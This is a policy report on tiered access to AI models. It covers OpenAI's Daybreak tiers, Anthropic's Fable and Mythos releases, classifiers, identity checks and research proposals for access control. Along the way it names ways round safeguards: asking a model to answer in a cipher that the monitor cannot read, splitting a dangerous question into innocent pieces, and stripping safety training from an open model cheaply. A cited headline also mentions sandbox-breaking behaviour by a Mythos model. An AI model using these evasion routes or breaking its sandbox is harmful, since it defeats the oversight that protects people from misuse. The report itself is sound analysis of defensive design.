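# Tiered access to AI capabilities: sorting users and requests, and matching safeguards to each tier

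## What does an access tier change?

Tiered access means offering an artificial intelligence (AI) model under several sets of rules at once. A company that runs a model on its own servers can choose, for each user or request, which model answers, which precautions apply and how fast the answer arrives. An access tier fixes those choices in advance. Developers previously applied one set of rules to every customer. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, moved to tiers for their strongest functions in cybersecurity and biology. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders may use the most advanced tools.

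### The dual-use problem

Suppose someone gives an AI model some server code and asks it to show that a flaw in the code can be exploited. A security engineer would want the demonstration to convince colleagues that the flaw is worth interrupting their work to fix, and to check the fix by running it again. A criminal would use it to break into the server. Both can send the same request with the same code. A provider with a single rule for everyone must either refuse, which leaves the engineer without help, or answer, which also helps the criminal.

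A dual-use request is one whose answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic, explaining how it filters requests to its public model Claude Fable 5, says that context separates the good case from the bad one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The text of a request is a poor guide to either, because an honest tester and a thief can both write "I have permission".

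Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. They range from prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, where attackers gain far more than defenders, to benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw, reading logs after an incident or taking apart malware to see how it works. Between them, low-risk dual use covers work that leans towards defence, such as scanning systems that are already open to the public. High-risk dual use covers the daily work of professional testers that looks exactly like an attack because it imitates one: penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system), taking over accounts with higher privileges, and developing exploits (code that turns a flaw into a way in). The request about the server code is high-risk dual use.

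These boundaries are judgements about consequences, and some of them change over time. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use a few of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading antivirus software, but it prohibits them because they are so common in real attacks. Finding a flaw counts as low-risk if other widely available models could find it too, and otherwise as high-risk. So the same request from the same person can change category when a competitor releases a better model.

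The same difficulty arises in biology. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported a test in which its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use this kind of virus to deliver gene therapies, but the company noted that the same predictive ability could help a malicious user design a dangerous virus.

### What a tier varies, and what a provider sorts by

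A provider can give different users different models. In April 2026, OpenAI offered users in the highest tiers of its security programme GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI made this model by training its general model, GPT-5.4, further for security work, and it refuses fewer security requests than GPT-5.4 does.

An access tier can also keep the same model and change the safeguards, which are measures that block, reroute, limit or record requests to reduce misuse. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when it released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 went to the public with filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for both products, storing prompts and answers so that staff can investigate misuse. A stricter measure is to give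 users the model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product in which Mythos 5 reads a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never writes a prompt to Mythos 5, so they cannot ask it for an exploit.

The remaining settings are speed and volume. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a later version, approved customers can buy a fast mode at twice the normal price. Volume limits often have more to do with scarce computing capacity than with misuse. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), subscribers on several paid plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on the model for one week in July. After that, they had to buy usage credits.

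A provider can decide who gets which settings based on who the user is, what the request contains, or what the user declares. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists restricting a model to vetted users and monitoring requests for misuse as separate measures. It also suggests linking them by restricting users who often set off the monitors.

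Declarations, in which users say that a request is for security work, are the least familiar of these signals. OpenAI runs its security tiers under the name Daybreak, with a lower tier called Blue and a higher one called Red. In Codex, the company's coding app, an approved user turns on a Daybreak switch to get looser safeguards for a request. Anyone can claim to be doing security work, so the declaration counts only when it comes from an account that OpenAI has already approved. The switch is off by default, so an approved engineer who is writing an ordinary web page stays under the ordinary rules.

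The table gives one example for each combination.

| The provider sorts by | Model | Safeguards | Speed and volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations | OpenAI reduces refusals on its GPT-6 Sol model for approved defenders | Anthropic gave some paid plans a temporary Fable 5 allowance |
| What is asked | A biology question to Fable 5 goes to a less capable model | Fable 5's filters aim to stop a request for ransomware and pass a request to read logs | Hypothetical: a provider caps exploit requests at ten a day |
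| What the asker declares | An approved organisation marks its request "Daybreak Red" to use GPT-5.6 Cyber | A Codex user turns on the Daybreak switch | A Mythos 5.2 customer selects fast mode |

Access tiers need not form a single ranking. Anthropic's launch plan for Fable 5 included a programme for biologists that removed the biology and chemistry filters but left the cybersecurity filters in place. At OpenAI, the effect of a tier depends on the model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but changes nothing on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, where only Red reduces them. The term "higher tier" is therefore imprecise unless it specifies which safeguards change and on which model.

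### Classifiers, errors and identity checks

Providers usually sort by content using a classifier, which scores how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. The classifier is either a separate model or a small component that takes the main model's internal state as input. If a user asks Fable 5 to write ransomware, the classifier should give the request a high score and stop the main model from responding.

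The provider can refuse a flagged request or use a fallback, which means answering with a less capable model. At launch, flagged requests to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic later named Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. A fallback is meant to give a student with an innocent question about cells a decent answer, while giving someone planning harm less help than the strongest model could.

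Classifiers flag some legitimate requests as harmful and miss some harmful ones. The first kind of error is a false positive, such as flagging a routine debugging question because it looks like a search for weaknesses. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, so if it flags 95 of 100 harmful requests, its recall is 95%. After researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's filters in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures recall on one technique and doesn't show how well the classifier handles methods nobody has reported yet.

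A provider can generally raise a given classifier's recall by flagging more requests, but this also produces more false positives. Anthropic deliberately has its classifier block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company acknowledged that its improved June classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging work. At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure combines correct and mistaken flags and doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through.

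Sorting by person requires identity verification, a check that a user is who they say they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an individual to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes to take a live selfie on a phone. Photocopies, digital licences and employee badges do not count. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. Because these checks do not establish a user's purpose, applicants for trusted access (a programme that loosens some safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked) must also describe their work.

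A provider can apply different rules to different people only if it can tell them apart. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required the company to keep foreign nationals out. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July.

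### From one interface to several levels

All of this assumes that the developer keeps the model on its own machines. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) named this arrangement. The alternative at the time was to release what is now called an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Under structured access, users send requests through an interface without receiving a copy of the model. The developer restricts what they may do with it and must also prevent them from modifying the system to remove those restrictions. An early example was OpenAI's paid interface to its language model GPT-3. The paper already mentioned vetting users, giving different kinds of users different access, and capping the number of requests.

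Commercial models have long been available through an interface, but different levels of access took longer to arrive. OpenAI said it would explore "tiered access to enhanced capabilities" for people working on cyber defence, and started the programme on 5 February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The programme was prompted by GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's most capable model for security work at the time. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for all users and, in the same announcement, opened a pilot for defenders. It added further tiers in April.

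Anthropic began with tight restrictions on access. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme, announced on 7 April, that gave a limited group of organisations securing critical software a model that the public could not use. The company's separate verification programme for security professionals had a single level until 6 October, when the company split it into three.

### One request at three levels

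Suppose the engineer's request, "show that this flaw can be exploited", first comes from an anonymous account, one whose holder the provider has not verified. Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5 class exploit development as high-risk dual use, so the classifier should flag the request and pass it to the fallback model. That model may still help the user. In the Amazon case, Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw, and when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, all eight succeeded, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The tier therefore withholds very little unless the flaw is so hard to exploit that only the strongest model would succeed.

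A verified defender has a better chance, though how much better depends on how each company words its tiers. The entry level in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Defense Access, covers "vulnerability triage and validation", while exploit development belongs to the next level up. The engineer's request could involve both, because writing working attack code is sometimes the only convincing way to confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue covers less. It includes triage and checking that a patch works, but "exploit validation or development" appears under Red. The same engineer with the same credentials could plausibly get a demonstration from one company and a refusal from the other.

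The request is in scope for an approved testing firm. Anthropic's Red Team Access is for exploit development and authorised penetration testing, and a firm can support its application with evidence such as a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. OpenAI's Daybreak Red adds models specialised for security work. Neither approval removes every restriction. OpenAI warns that some safeguards can still apply, and Anthropic prohibits extortion and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) at every level.

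The firm's business is testing other people's systems, which raises a problem the engineer doesn't have. By default, Anthropic's approval covers only a firm's own code and infrastructure. Work for clients needs a second approval, usually on the condition that the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished, reviewed results. The seven words of the request cannot show whether a particular client has agreed to a test, so both companies rely on the terms the firm accepted when it joined.

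## What tier schemes have been proposed?

OpenAI and Anthropic each combine several sorting rules in their tiers. Researchers' proposals tend to use one main rule, which makes it easier to see what that rule can do. The four conceptual schemes described here sort by the model's capability, the subject of the answer, the user's role in defending computer systems, and the user's stated purpose. The proposals draw on banking, biology and tests of individual safeguards, but none reports running a complete scheme and measuring its effect on misuse or legitimate work.

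### Sorting by the model's capability

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose restricting access to AI systems more tightly as their potential for harm grows. The lowest tier, AI for Learning, contains small models for teaching that anyone may download or use anonymously. The middle tier, AI for Exploration, serves research and product development, and its requirements for registration, identity checks and usage records get stricter as the models get stronger. The top tier, Full-Scale Frontier AI, is open only to vetted organisations with approved purposes. These organisations use the model through a hosted service, whose operator logs their use and can cut them off.

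The scheme assigns tiers to whole systems. An assessor rates each system from 1 to 3 on four scales, and the highest rating decides:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, stakes of the field, use and safety record)

A coding agent might rate 2 for capability, 1 for its field and 2 for use and safety, but 3 for autonomy because it works for long periods with authority over outside systems. With that autonomy rating, it goes in the top tier. The developer can't lower the tier by calling the agent a teaching aid, since a declared purpose can only raise a tier. If a system rates below the top tier and its developer has not yet shown that its safeguards hold, the assessor can place it one tier higher until the developer does. This is MAIAM's only rule for unclear cases, and it doesn't help with an unclear request.

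Toh and Jain also write their principle as a ceiling, X ≤ B, where X is the breadth of access, from 0 (none) to 1 (anyone may download the model anonymously). B never rises as capability, autonomy or stakes increase, and never falls as the evidence of safety improves. B reaches zero at a level of capability that nobody should build. They assign no numbers, so an assessor could not use the formula to find a boundary.

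Toh and Jain prefer that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, set the boundaries between tiers using published criteria. Developers could rate their own systems quickly, but nobody would check the ratings. Legislators could fix thresholds, but the process would be slow and the thresholds coarse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists the lack of standard capability thresholds among the gaps on the developers' side, so the independent body would have to write many of the criteria itself.

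The proposal's graphs are illustrative, and its evidence supports the narrower claim that developers should not publish the parameters of frontier models. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using less than $200 of computing. A developer who has tested the original model knows little about such altered copies and cannot monitor or recall them.

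Capability is a sound basis for deciding whether to publish a model, because anyone who downloads it gets all its abilities at once, but it is too coarse for deciding which users may make which requests. MAIAM assigns a frontier model one tier, even though the model can both explain photosynthesis and help redesign a virus. Basing that tier on the model's highest rating makes the problem worse, because a model that reaches the top tier for its hacking ability becomes as hard for a botanist to use as for anyone else.

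Toh and Jain answer that learners don't need the strongest model, and that their scale for high-stakes fields covers specialised systems. The point about learners is fair for school pupils, but not for scientists whose legitimate work needs the same ability that makes the model dangerous. The scale still moves a whole system up or down, which is a problem for a general-purpose model because it has no single field.

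Finer sorting is easier with specialised tools because each does only a few things. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) tie the checks on a user to each tool's risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a summary of their framework, says they also weigh security against fair access for legitimate researchers.

For general-purpose models, *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions models refuse, divides content into three classes instead. It recommends that developers remove the first class from the training data and refuse it to everyone except researchers testing the removal. The second class could be available to verified scientists with institutional oversight, and the third would be open to everyone. Developers could still deny verified scientists material on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law specially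 controls. Everyone could then use the same capable model, and whether they needed a credential would depend on the subject of the answer.

### Sorting by the subject of the answer

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how such a system could work. It addresses an attack that content filters handle badly. A filter should refuse a request to modify a virus so that it escapes the immune system, but an attacker can instead ask a series of ordinary technical questions, such as which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers also ask such questions, and an attacker can easily invent an innocent explanation, so Wybitul wants the evidence about a user to come from outside the conversation.

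A classifier would assign each answer to a risk category, and the system would check whether the user holds the credential for that category. A first version would have two categories. General programming and everyday questions would need no credential. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would need proof of affiliation, namely a work email address and confirmation from an authorised person at the institution. Outside companies that already verify identities would check this proof. Comparable checks exist in neighbouring fields, though *BioTIER* notes that nobody has systematically deployed them for AI biosecurity. Clearly harmful requests would stay blocked for everyone.

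In Wybitul's scheme, when the classifier is confident that an answer belongs to a restricted category, an unverified user gets a refusal that specifies the missing credential. When the classifier is unsure, the user gets the answer, and the provider keeps a fuller log and reviews it afterwards. This spares honest users some mistaken refusals. But the review happens after the user already has the answer, so an attacker would benefit from keeping every question borderline.

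All of this depends on the classifier. If the classifier is a separate model, it has to be fast, so it tends to be smaller and less capable than the model it monitors. Users can exploit this gap, for example by asking the larger model to answer in a cipher that the classifier can't decode.

Wybitul proposes building the detector into the main model with a technique called gradient routing. During training, a program uses examples to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The gradient gives the direction and size of each adjustment. Normally, every example can change every parameter, but gradient routing restricts which examples change which parameters. In Wybitul's design, only texts labelled as advanced virology adjust a small added module, called an expert, so specialist knowledge should collect there. A gate controls whether the expert contributes to an answer,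 and a separate training signal teaches the gate to open for virology.

Suppose an unverified user asks about the surface proteins. The model begins to answer, and the gate opens because the answer draws on the virology expert. A program outside the model detects the open gate, finds no credential and stops the output. Wybitul expects this to remove the gap between model and monitor, because the gate acts as the detector and works on the model's internal representation of the subject. Writing the final text in a cipher should therefore make no difference. Training also favours opening the gate for virology questions, since the model answers them better with the expert switched on.

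The argument holds only if the virology knowledge stays in the expert. If the rest of the model learns enough of it, the model can answer with the gate shut and without a check. Wybitul presents the design as a hypothesis and ran no experiment.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, have since tested part of the idea. They trained models with added modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Within each layer that has modules, the calculation is a sum:

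layer output = general part + m₁ × virology module + m₂ × cybersecurity module + …

The provider switches each module on or off by setting its m to 1 or 0. To measure how much knowledge is lost when a module is switched off, Roland and colleagues compared the remaining model with an ordinary model partway through training. When they labelled only half the training texts by subject, switching modules off left a model about as good on the missing subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. Leaving the labelled texts out of training instead gave a figure of 85%, meaning more of the restricted knowledge survived. When every text was labelled, the two methods performed about equally.

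Even at 60%, a model retains much of its ability in the removed subject. Roland and colleagues suspect that much of what a small model learns about any subject is general command of language, which it can pick up from other texts. The removal became more thorough as they went from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but they have not tried it on models of commercial size. Unlike Wybitul's scheme, their experiment has no learned gate, and the provider decides in advance which modules a user gets. The results therefore support removing virology from an unverified user's model, but they do not show whether a gate would reliably detect a virology question.

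Restricting several subjects at once may also degrade a model more than restricting each alone. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) adapted existing models of 1.7 billion parameters so that a provider could weaken chosen parts for each user. Restrictions that were harmless alone could together make the model less fluent and worse at permitted subjects. On new questions, the settings the team had chosen for one model suppressed at most half as much hazardous knowledge as before, and the cybersecurity setting suppressed none. Separating subjects during the original training looks more promising than adding restrictions later, though the two teams used different models and tests.

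### Sorting by the user's role in defence

In 2025, a group of researchers proposed an approach called differential access, which takes into account how much the public gains when an institution gets a stronger tool. A credential can show that someone belongs to the institution, but it is little evidence of that gain. Writing later in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the researchers described differential access as a strategy to "tilt the cybersecurity balance toward defense".

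The proposal covers only cybersecurity and, like MAIAM, begins with the model's ability. An assessor uses a scale that runs from no skills to those of a well-resourced state, and the model's best score in any area counts. There are three approaches:

- **Promote Access** suits weaker models. The developer encourages defenders to adopt them and may publish them openly.
- **Manage Access** suits stronger ones. Major software suppliers might get nearly everything. Smaller security firms might get demonstration exploits but no detailed plan for attacking a named target, and the public would keep the ordinary safeguards.
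- **Deny by Default** is for models that could give a minor criminal the power of a state. A few defenders might use such a model directly. Others would get only its results, such as a report on a simulated attack against their own systems.

The developer also ranks defenders by how much depends on them and how safely they could use the tool. Cloud providers and operating system makers score high on both. Power and water companies are just as critical but often lack security staff. Independent security researchers are less critical, but they can start using the tool quickly and find flaws in software that many others rely on.

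Such a scheme needs considerable infrastructure, starting with identity checks. An applicant describes the intended use, the developer or an outside accreditor vets the organisation and its staff, and approved users log in with hardware security keys. Each account has its own settings, such as usage limits, access to security tools, and classifiers that block exploit requests from people without approval. The developer also logs activity to spot stolen accounts and misuse. Because those logs could expose a defender's own weak points, the proposal includes ways to analyse them without decrypting them.

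The response to an ambiguous request depends on the account's level and on classifiers, which the researchers concede still need work. A defender whose legitimate work is blocked can ask the developer to lift a particular restriction for a justified use. The evidence consists of worked examples. The researchers acknowledge that there are still no detailed studies of AI-enabled attacks, which makes it hard to justify any particular level of restriction.

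Favouring defenders can mean favouring large technology companies, which are the easiest to vet. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that the launch partners of Anthropic's Project Glasswing include 12 major technology firms. Federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appear less involved. The original proposal would reach weaker organisations through the security firms that already serve them, and would add training and discounts. This is reasonable, since a water company with no security staff would gain little from access alone. The Lawfare article criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for having no concrete strategy for providing support beyond access.

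### Sorting by the stated purpose

Shah and colleagues propose that the developer first decide which uses justify access to a dangerous ability. Users would then submit a statement of intended use, much as many universities require scientists to submit plans for dual-use research to a review body. The developer could also ask for government-issued identification and check terrorist lists, news reports and the applicant's past prompts.

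After approval, the developer keeps comparing the user's prompts with the statement. An unexpected jump in volume, a new account owner or a connection from a sanctioned country would be a reason to look closer. Shah and colleagues take these signals from banking. When US banks had to report transactions over $10,000 in a day, some customers split large sums into smaller ones to avoid the reports, and the law later made the splitting itself a crime. Wybitul's attacker also splits a question into smaller ones to avoid detection. A developer can ban users for evading the monitors, but has to notice the pattern first.

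Fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on their own data, needs separate limits because it can add a dangerous ability or remove safeguards. Shah and colleagues suggest that the customer give the dataset to the developer, whose staff would do the training and test the result before returning it. Testing is needed because even datasets that look harmless can weaken a model's safeguards.

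Approved users would get what the paper calls Model[with-X], where X is the dangerous ability, and everyone else would get Model[no-X]. The developer could run these as separate models, or give everyone the same model and check permissions only when a request involves X. The second option is similar to Wybitul's scheme and needs an equally good detector. Shah and colleagues describe a small model that screens all prompts and passes uncertain ones to a larger model. They support the access review with precedents from banking and gene synthesis rather than a trial, and describe access control for AI as an emerging area.

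The obvious objection is that people lie about their purposes. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on authorisation in systems of several AI agents, argues that a system can check whether an action follows a rule but can only estimate what a user intends, because no later event settles the question. If so, even a careful review can't verify a stated purpose.

The statement is still useful as a commitment, because the developer can compare later prompts with it and has grounds for closing the account if they don't match. This requires both identity checks and monitoring. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), which adapts rules against money laundering to biological AI, points out that identity checks alone miss gradual misuse and that monitoring alone can't show who was responsible.

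### One virologist, four schemes

| Scheme | Sorts by | Who verifies | Unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toh and Jain | The model's capability, autonomy, field, use and safety record | An independent body rates each model | An unproven model can move up one tier |
| Wybitul | The subject of the answer and the user's credential | Outside identity companies | The user gets the answer and the provider reviews it later |
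| Differential access | The model's hacking skill and the defender's importance and security | The developer or an outside accreditor | The account's level and a classifier decide, and the defender can request an exception |
| Shah and colleagues | The user's purpose, identity and later behaviour | The developer | A larger model takes a second look |

Suppose a university virologist designing a vaccine asks a frontier model the question about antibodies and surface proteins. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives virologists studying pathogens as an example of users who should get access to dual-use abilities after verification. Three of the four schemes could give her access, but their requirements differ.

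Under MAIAM, a vaccine researcher's university must be a vetted organisation with an approved purpose, but no further rule applies to her question. If she instead asks a small open model in the lowest tier, nobody checks anything and she gets whatever answer the model can give. In Wybitul's scheme, the size of the model makes no difference. The system finds her university credential and she gets the answer, which the provider logs. Shah and colleagues would ask for her identity document and a statement about her vaccine project, and would allow the question because it fits the project.

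Differential access ranks defenders of computer systems, so it has no place for a researcher in a biology laboratory. For some highly capable models, the proposal even considers removing biology capabilities so that a rogue employee at a security firm could not misuse them. An AI provider that applied the same logic to biology would rank laboratories by how much public health depends on them, and would probably put a large vaccine manufacturer ahead of a small university group.

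The schemes differ even more if her situation changes slightly. If she leaves the university to work independently, she loses the credential that Wybitul requires, but she could still send a statement and a passport to Shah and colleagues' reviewers. If she stays but switches to an unrelated virus, she still passes Wybitul's credential check, but monitoring that compares her requests with her stated purpose should flag the change. If she intends harm but asks only questions that fit her vaccine project, she can pass every check that applies to her, and investigators would have only the logs to work from.

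## How do the OpenAI and Anthropic schemes work?

The OpenAI and Anthropic schemes resemble several of these proposals. Both companies ask applicants who they are and what work they do, as Shah and colleagues suggest, and both keep some safeguards running after approval. Both also favour defenders. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is close to the reasoning behind differential access. The main difference is that OpenAI trains separate models for its most trusted security users, whereas Anthropic gives such users the model it already sells to the public, with some of the filters removed. Both companies revise their rules often, so these details are as of early December 2026.

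### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot in February and had grown to three levels by the time of GPT-5.5, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page. The default model was for ordinary secure coding. Verified defenders could use the same model with more precise safeguards for work such as analysing malware. A purpose-built version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for people authorised to attack systems to test them, and OpenAI checked those users more strictly.

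OpenAI introduced the Daybreak name in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. The present tiers date from 10 August, when OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced Blue and Red and a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates on the leading models, which gave them reason to want a change.

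System-level safeguards outside an OpenAI model screen security requests and can block them. If a request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because OpenAI trained it to refuse some kinds of work. In August, Daybreak Blue removed the system-level screening on the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own refusals in place. To reduce those refusals, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol further and reserved the resulting model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for Red.

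OpenAI measured the difference with an internal set of requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber. In one published example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped a user who wanted code for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies.

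The 2.0% figure comes from a test of the work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it doesn't show how well Blue handles malware analysis or incident response, which are what Blue is for. The test also measures how often a model completes a request, not how good it is at security work. Results on skill were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse at finding flaws and writing them up, and worse on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns. A team that moves from Blue to Red can therefore expect far fewer refusals, but better performance only on some tasks.

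### Which models Blue and Red cover

OpenAI has released several generations of models since August but has not extended Blue to all of them. The table is based on the company's help page as of the end of November. Sol, Luna, Terra and Astra are general-purpose models, and the Cyber models are specialised.

| OpenAI model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
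| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals after a separate approval |

Under the exception in the second row, an employee who has only Blue approval can still get reduced refusals on those three models if their organisation holds Red. The employee needs their own Red approval for GPT-6.2. GPT-5.5-Cyber remains available to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will remove it from its API on 1 February 2027.

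So Blue lags behind the newest models. A likely reason is their hacking ability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed Astra after it reached a critical level in safety tests. In November, OpenAI said it was working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Until it does, a Blue user with a security task must choose between the newest model under ordinary safeguards and an older one that refuses less.

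GPT-6 Cyber is effectively a level above Red, though OpenAI doesn't call it one. Every organisation with Red may use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires approval specific to that model, which OpenAI gives only after checking the organisation's security setup. API requests must also come from network addresses that the organisation has registered.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and protect their account with a physical security key. The August announcement described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations, but Red now accepts only business and enterprise organisations, apart from a few individuals who have access as an exception. An enterprise applies once for all OpenAI products, through one of its administrators, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its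 security skills and the work it wants to do, but it doesn't publish a checklist of accepted evidence or a target review time.

After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI withdrew Blue from the affected individual accounts and invited their owners to reapply under the current rules.

### From approval to a request

Approval alone changes nothing for the user. Suppose the engineer with the flawed server code works for a retailer that OpenAI approves for Blue. The standard safeguards still apply to her next request because two more switches are off.

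The first belongs to her employer. Many companies use OpenAI's models through its API, which lets their own software send requests. Each company's API account contains projects with separate access keys. An account owner must enable Blue for a specific project other than the default one, and the change can take about 15 minutes. For staff who use the Codex app with a ChatGPT login, an administrator grants Blue to a role, such as "security team", and assigns people to that role.

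The engineer controls the second switch. In the API, she sends her request with a key from the enabled project and fills in two fields:

- `model` names the model that should answer, for example `gpt-6-sol`.
- `access_programs.cyber` names the access tier, either `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`.

The tier and `model` fields work independently. If her company later gets Red and she writes `daybreak_red`, OpenAI does not move her to a specialised model, so she must also change `model` to `gpt-5.6-cyber`. Even with Red approval, she should keep `daybreak_blue` for GPT-6 Sol. If an approved Red user leaves the tier field out of a request to GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies the standard safeguards. In Codex, the Daybreak switch replaces the tier field, and command-line users can type `/daybreak`.

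This arrangement separates a company's different uses. The retailer may also run a shopping assistant on an OpenAI model. OpenAI prohibits using Daybreak in customer-facing products, and if the assistant sends its requests through another project, the standard safeguards apply when a shopper asks it for an exploit. The per-request field further limits the looser access to requests that someone has marked as security work.

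A developer can easily write `daybreak_blue` into every request that a project sends, including requests that have nothing to do with defence. The field can prevent accidents, such as an approved company loosening safeguards where it didn't mean to, but it offers little protection against a dishonest employee who already has the right key. Protection against that person depends on the original approval, the owner's choice of users and the safeguards that remain.

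Some safeguards remain even under Red. OpenAI can block, slow down or reroute a request that appears high-risk or too ambiguous, and the model can still decline. An API user may then receive an error called `cyber_policy`. OpenAI advises checking the settings first and then contacting support, because users may not be able to tell a refusal from a setting they forgot to switch.

### One Anthropic model under two names

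Anthropic has continued to release a public Fable and a restricted Mythos, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that classifiers on Fable 5.2 block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. Blocked cybersecurity requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, although two newer generations of Opus exist.

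Mythos is for verified users, but Anthropic's powerful hacking models no longer all carry that name. In September, the company released Opus 5.5 to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity evaluation in the document. Anthropic could release it publicly because classifiers blocked the dangerous work, as they do on Fable. Unlike Fable, Opus has no second name for its less restricted form. Approved defenders and ordinary customers both select Opus 5.5, and the account's tier determines what the classifiers allow.

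Mythos 5.2 has since moved slightly ahead again. In a test on 1,829 published software flaws, it rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled rediscovered 81.3%. A verified team using Opus therefore gets most of Mythos's ability to find known kinds of flaw.

Anthropic can work with a single model because it relies heavily on classifiers for protection. When the company tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often, so removing the classifiers makes a large difference. At OpenAI, removing the outside screening from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the completion of advanced attack requests by only half a percentage point, because the model itself still refused. Those refusals provide a second barrier if the screening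 fails. Anthropic's approach makes it easier to offer several tiers, since the company can adjust a classifier without training another model, but more depends on that classifier.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In October, Anthropic split its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and merged Project Glasswing into it, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Every tier now includes Mythos, whereas the old programme covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Access is much wider than in April, when Anthropic chose which organisations could use its first Mythos model. Now a freelance bug hunter with a paid plan and a passport can apply to use the latest one, though only for defensive work.

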